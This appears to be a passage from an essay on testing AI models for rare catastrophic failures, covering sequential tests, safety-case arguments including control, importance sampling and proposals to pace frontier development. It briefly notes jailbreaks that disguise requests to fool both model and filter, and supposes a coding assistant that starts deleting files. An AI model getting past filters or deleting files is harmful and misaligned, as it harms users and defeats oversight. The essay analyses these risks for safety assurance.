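4. The tester rejects the model if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20.

With no failures, the tester accepts after 3,327 tests. One failure raises that to about 5,880. If two failures occur within the first 1,787 tests, the tester rejects immediately.

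If the model is acceptable, the ratio averages exactly 1 after any number of tests. Because the ratio is also never negative, a theorem by Jean Ville shows that the chance it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The same argument applied to the inverted ratio limits the chance of accepting an unacceptable model. Both limits hold however often the tester checks the results.

A fixed-length test with both error rates at 5% or less needs about 6,300 inputs. An acceptable model with a failure probability of 0.01% has a 72% chance of passing the sequential test after 3,327 inputs, so the sequential test often needs only about half as many. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't make a one-in-a-billion target reachable. The test also covers only one version of the model, so a developer who retrains the model after a failure has to reset the ratio to 1.

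### When one failure is too many

For many uses of a language model, the failure rate is what matters. A shop that uses one to answer questions about refunds can weigh the cost of wrong answers against the savings, and random testing works well for this. Other failures are unacceptable even once, such as giving someone working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any such failure in a year is at most 1%. If the service handles N requests a year, the failure probability per request must be below about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300N tests without a failure, or 300 years of the service's traffic, whatever N is. Forecasts that extrapolate from the most dangerous test queries can estimate the risk from fewer tests, but they can be wrong by several powers of ten.

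Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer could argue in place of a clean record. They ask for the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period to be below a threshold, with 0.1% as an example, and for lower thresholds where the harm is worse. They sort the arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model couldn't cause the catastrophe even if it tried.
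- **Control.** Outside measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause the catastrophe but reliably won't.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge it safe.

Rare inputs do the most damage to arguments that a model is trustworthy, because an input can be too rare to appear in an evaluation and still common enough to appear in use. An inability argument avoids this problem. Testers train the model to perform as well as possible on tasks that stand in for building a weapon and see whether it succeeds, rather than searching for the one request that makes it help build one. A model that fails after this training should also fail when it receives a rare request. The argument holds only if the training drew out everything the model can do, and it stops working once models become capable enough to succeed at the tasks.

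Targeted search is another way to get more from each test. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method for vehicles, drones and robots in which testers update a statistical model after each test to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions probably lies, then run the next test near it. They then draw some tests from the suspected unsafe conditions and the rest from normal operation, and use importance sampling to correct for the oversampling, as Angell and colleagues did for language models.

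For example, suppose a danger zone comes up in one operation out of 10,000, and the system fails in half of those cases. A thousand ordinary tests have about a 5% chance of showing any failure. If half of the thousand tests are drawn from the zone instead, about 250 fail, and correcting for the oversampling gives an estimate of about 1 in 20,000, which is the true failure rate. DNV reports that in simulations of a car's cruise control and a small drone, this method gave steadier estimates and tighter upper bounds than ordinary random tests.

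The method works best when testers have some idea where to look for failures. In the example, only the 500 ordinary tests cover the rest of the system's operation. If all 500 pass, up to 0.6% of operations could still fail somewhere nobody suspected. DNV also stresses that the bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic.

Changing the system can reduce risk more than measuring it does. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter out some kinds of answer, or limit sensitive abilities to vetted users. If 1,000 approved biologists each make 100 requests a day, those abilities are exposed to 100,000 requests a day instead of 100 million, and a determined attacker has to get through the vetting first. Developers can also prove properties of the ordinary code around the model.

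Developers often multiply the failure rates of their protections together, but as with the three voting programs, this is valid only if the failures are independent. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 and a filter misses one harmful answer in 100, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in a million. But a jailbreak that disguises a request may well fool both. In the worst case, the filter misses every harmful answer and the rate stays at one in 10,000. To support the one-in-a-million figure by testing the combined system, testers would have to run the model and filter together on 3 million requests without a harmful answer getting through.

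Monitoring a system after release helps when harm is slow or reversible. If a coding assistant starts deleting files, its developer can withdraw it within hours, and the damage depends more on how quickly that happens than on the failure rate before release. But withdrawing a model can't recover a nerve agent recipe that someone already has.

### Stopping as an excuse

One objection to stopping is that testing keeps finding failures. OSS-Fuzz found thousands of vulnerabilities in trusted libraries, and FAR.AI broke two leading language models for under $300 each. A developer who cites the mathematics of diminishing returns is making an excuse if outsiders can still find failures in an afternoon.

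The objection is right about those cases, and the value-of-information rule leads to the same conclusion. When failures are still easy to find, the next test is valuable because it is likely to lead to a repair or a delayed release. In Butler and Finelli's debugging example, the early versions failed on a large share of inputs. Even after six stages, a random input had about one chance in 1,300 of exposing a failure, which was high enough that testing should have continued. The case for stopping applies to random testing that has found no failures for a long time, but not to a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

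The worry about motives is harder to answer. The company that decides when to stop testing usually earns money by stopping early, and it can choose the assumptions behind that decision. In the earlier example, where each answer was worth one cent, a developer who puts the cost of a failure at $5 instead of $50 can release a model that fails ten times as often. Writing down the costs, thresholds and stopping rule before testing makes it harder to choose assumptions that favor early release, and so does letting someone outside the company decide.

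If systems are released despite insufficient evidence, every developer has a reason to conclude that further testing is pointless. Restricting access or blocking release removes that incentive, because developers then gain nothing by stopping early. The mathematics shows only that more random tests won't settle the question, so it doesn't justify resolving the doubt in the developer's favour.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

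Language models have no agreed standard for when to stop testing. The UK AI Security Institute's testers eventually broke every system they examined, so they could not stop on the grounds that they had found no failures. The institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes to break a system. This measure suits a threat from people with limited time, but to decide whether a figure such as seven hours is enough protection, someone still has to judge who the attackers are and what they could do with the model's answer.

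Safety cases are meant to turn that judgement into an argument that others can inspect. Clymer and colleagues worry that a developer may leave an important threat out of its safety case and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both, with independent experts writing the risk case. They also recommend that auditors keep checking after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument. In 2024 they rated the arguments available to developers, and none scored full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

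Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that the idea is still not ready because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In this view, reviewers would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Westover adds that reviewing each deployment misses other dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model.

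Westover's prediction about how reviewers would behave is plausible but untested, and it would apply to any rule that leaves room for judgement. The proposed alternative is a stopgap that would either bar companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research or cap the computing power they use for that research. This leaves much less room for judgement, because an inspector could check a model's date without deciding whether the model is safe.

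Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a milder rule of this type. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, on its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

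Lifland welcomes the 14-day waiting period but wants a longer one. In the forecasting model Lifland's group uses, the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to agree on when the evidence is sufficient, and a company can't shorten it by choosing easier tests. But waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself, so the benefit depends on what people do in that time. The proposed limit covers only the use of a model to build better models, and the company could still offer it to customers in the meantime. At 100 million requests a day, 90 days would bring 9 billion, and if none led to a failure, the rule of three would put the probability of failure per request below one in 3 billion.

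That bound would apply to customers' requests and would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it writes training code for its successor, the use that the wait postpones. Evaluators would have to spend the 90 days testing the model on that kind of work, where they can run far fewer tests and may not recognise a failure. A fixed wait also ends on schedule even if they find something alarming on the last day. Amodei's outline therefore includes a government power to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and whoever holds that power will again have to judge whether the evidence is enough.
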